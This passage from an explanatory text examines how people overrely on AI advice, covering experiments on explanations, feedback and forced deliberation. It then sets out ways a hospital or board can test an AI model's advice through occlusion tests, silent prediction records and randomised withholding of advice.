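People may skip checks that take too much effort, which would explain some of the conflict. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on 731 people who had to find the exit of a maze. An AI suggested an exit, and in some versions the screen also highlighted a path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path ran through a wall.

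In small mazes, which people could solve easily by themselves, the path made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, it led people to accept fewer wrong exits. Written directions such as "left, left, up" were tedious to follow and worked no better than having no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer paid more. In simplified form, a check is worth making if

chance that the AI is wrong × gain from catching the error > effort of checking

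Suppose the AI is wrong in one case out of five and catching an error earns 50 cents. A check is then worth at most 10 cents of effort. Tracing a highlighted line might take less effort than that, and solving a large maze might take more.

Few explanations are as easy to check as a path through a maze. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, it proves that the exit is right, no matter how the AI found the path. Source code that passes a Lean check works the same way. But a heatmap over a lung doesn't prove that the patient is ill, or that the network used the lung.

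Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and replace it. A simulated AI was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice.

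On the meals that the AI got wrong, people without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. The rate was 8% for people who saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately, and 27% for people using designs that made them think. Those designs reduced the share who accepted the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%.

Over all the meals, however, people using the designs that made them think were right about as often as the others, 57% of the time compared with 56%. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, those who had to think must have found the right ingredient somewhat less often when the AI was right, roughly 67% of the time compared with 72%. They also considered the system more complex. Such a design makes sense where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

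### Feedback

People in these experiments often have little chance to learn when the AI fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis. That meta-analysis had found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, and that explanations did not help. Only ten of the studies included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

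Berger and colleagues compared the partners' combined performance with that of the better partner alone, in standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, combined performance was 0.31 below (95% interval: 0.48 below to 0.11 below). With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30 above, but the interval ran from 0.18 below to 0.48 above. Feedback made little difference in studies without explanations.

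This is the most hopeful finding about explanations, but it comes from comparing different studies. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Bansal and colleagues told their participants the right answer after every case, and explanations still gave no benefit beyond that of the AI's confidence score. In a hospital, the right answer may arrive months later or never.

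### How an explanation can create a false lesson

A convincing but unfaithful explanation can be worse than none because it can stop people from looking further. At the hospital whose network relies on a scanner's printed marker, staff without an explanation know that they are only guessing how the network works, and somebody may suggest covering the marker. They are less likely to try this if a heatmap highlights the lungs, because the question then seems settled.

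The map may contain almost no information. Suppose the staff start out 70% sure that the network uses the lungs. The mapping method would highlight the lungs for 90% of networks that use them, but also for 80% of networks that use the marker, because it mainly traces outlines. After seeing the map, the staff should put the probability at

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.63 / 0.87 ≈ 72%

If they take the map at face value, their confidence rises from 70% to near certainty, when it should have moved by only two percentage points. They have then learned a false lesson about why the network works, and they no longer see a reason to test it. The example is plausible because some real saliency maps look much the same even for networks with random weights.

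In MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi says that explanations make both experts and lay people overconfident in a system's advice. Yilun Zhou, another MIT researcher, points out that users cannot check an explanation against the model because they don't know how the model works.

The experiments on overreliance are only indirect evidence for this danger, because they mostly measure whether people accept wrong answers and seldom measure what people come to believe about the system. Kim and colleagues examined such beliefs more directly in a preliminary study, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Three who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected that idea.

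### Changing the input and keeping a record

An explanation is more useful if people treat it as a guess and test it. The hospital could run the network on 200 scans with the marker visible and again with it covered. It should also cover a patch of the same size elsewhere, because any change to a scan might alter the diagnosis. If covering the marker changes 60 diagnoses and covering the other patch changes four, the marker is affecting the network's diagnoses.

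Such a test needs few resources and puts no patient at risk, but changing only one feature at a time misses a cause when either of two features is enough for the diagnosis. The staff would have to remove both together, and 20 suspected features make 190 pairs. The test also shows only what the network responds to, not whether patients do better when doctors follow its advice.

Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought of, but not shortcuts that also work there. The test is therefore most useful when the new hospital differs in ways that might matter, such as its scanners and the kinds of patients it admits.

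Before adopting a network, a hospital can run it for a trial period in which the software records a prediction for each patient but shows it to nobody. The doctors record their own predictions too. Both must be recorded before the outcome is known, because people easily misremember what they expected and remember successes better than failures.

When the doctors and the network answer the same yes-or-no questions, only their disagreements show which is more accurate. Suppose they agree on 900 patients out of 1,000. Both are right equally often about those 900. If the network is right about 60 of the other 100, the doctors are right about 40, so the network is two percentage points more accurate overall. The staff can also read those 100 cases closely, which they couldn't do for all 1,000.

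A visible record probably influences people too. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports that people's trust in a model depends on both the accuracy its developers claim and the accuracy people observe in use. Making one's own prediction first may also help. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate prices before seeing the formula, those who then saw it corrected its errors better than participants had in the earlier experiments.

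A record is less informative when the decision affects what people can observe. A bank that refuses every applicant with a poor score never learns how many of them would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to a few of them.

### Withholding advice at random

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 similar decisions. Staff followed a network's advice in 900 of them, and 80% turned out well. They did not follow it in the other 100, and 70% turned out well. The difference is 10 percentage points, but chance alone could make it too large or too small. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

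0.80 − 0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 900 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.094

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a benefit of about 0.6 points, which would hardly be worthwhile, to one of 19.4 points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so another 900 cases in which staff followed the advice would barely narrow the interval.

The interval also accounts only for chance, and the staff may have ignored the advice mainly in difficult cases. The hospital can rule this out by having a computer hide the advice in randomly chosen cases.

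The hospital should then compare the cases in which staff saw the advice with those in which they didn't, whether or not they followed it. If it counted only the cases in which staff followed the advice, their choices would make the groups different again. If following the advice adds 10 points and staff follow it in 80% of the cases where they see it, the difference between the groups will be about 8 points. That figure is also more useful to the hospital, since its staff would go on ignoring some of the advice.

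The next table addresses how many cases should go without advice. It assumes that staff follow all the advice they see and that the results are again 80% and 70%.

| Cases without advice, out of 1,000 | 95% interval for the benefit, in points | Good outcomes lost if the true benefit is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −3.0 to 23.0 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.6 to 19.4 | 10 |
| 250 | 3.6 to 16.4 | 25 |
| 500 | 4.7 to 15.3 | 50 |

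Hiding the advice in 50 cases is not enough to tell whether it helps at all. If it does help, hiding it in 500 cases instead of 250 doubles the harm from withholding it but narrows the interval around the estimate only slightly. If the advice does harm, every case without it is a gain. The hospital can't know in advance whether hiding the advice will do harm or good.

That uncertainty is the main ethical defence of withholding. Medical ethicists use the term equipoise when experts don't know which of two options is better, and many consider random assignment acceptable while that uncertainty lasts. The defence weakens as evidence builds up, so the hospital should decide beforehand when it will look at the results and what would make it stop the trial. Patients should normally know about the trial and be able to refuse.

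It also matters what care the comparison group gets. In MASAI, the women in that group still had two radiologists read their scans, so nobody received less than the usual care. A hospital that has relied on a network for years may not be able to promise this, because its doctors may be out of practice. The best time for a trial is therefore before everyone has the system. If the hospital can't install it everywhere at once, it can draw lots to decide which departments go first and use the others for comparison until they get it too.

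The ethical problem hardly arises in many everyday uses. A shop manager can flip a coin to decide whether to look at the software's advice on where to place a display, and will lose very little by sometimes missing good advice.

A trial that shows a benefit doesn't show what produces it. The hospital would also need to cover the marker to find out whether the benefit is likely to continue with new scanners.

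### Decisions that are too rare to test

Some decisions are too rare for any of this to work. With equal groups and results of 80% and 70%, a company would need about 285 decisions before the interval excluded zero. At ten a year, that would take more than 28 years, and the network would have changed many times by then. A board that asks an AI whether to buy a competitor may never face a comparable choice again.

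The board can't test the decision, but it can test the advice by asking the AI the same question many times with the options in different orders, as in the train-ticket example. A stable recommendation can still be wrong, since the AI may make the same mistake every time.

The board could also test the model on past cases, but a language model's training data may include the outcomes. The board would need cases from after the model's training, or ones whose outcomes never became public. The board can also break the decision into smaller questions, such as how many customers will leave in the first three months. These questions have clear answers, and similar ones come up elsewhere in the business.

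Before it acts, the board should write down what it expects, why, and which results would count against that reason. Zollo found that written tools were associated with better acquisitions among experienced banks, which gives this some support. If the purchase goes well, the board will know whether its predictions came true, but it won't know what would have happened if it had ignored the AI.
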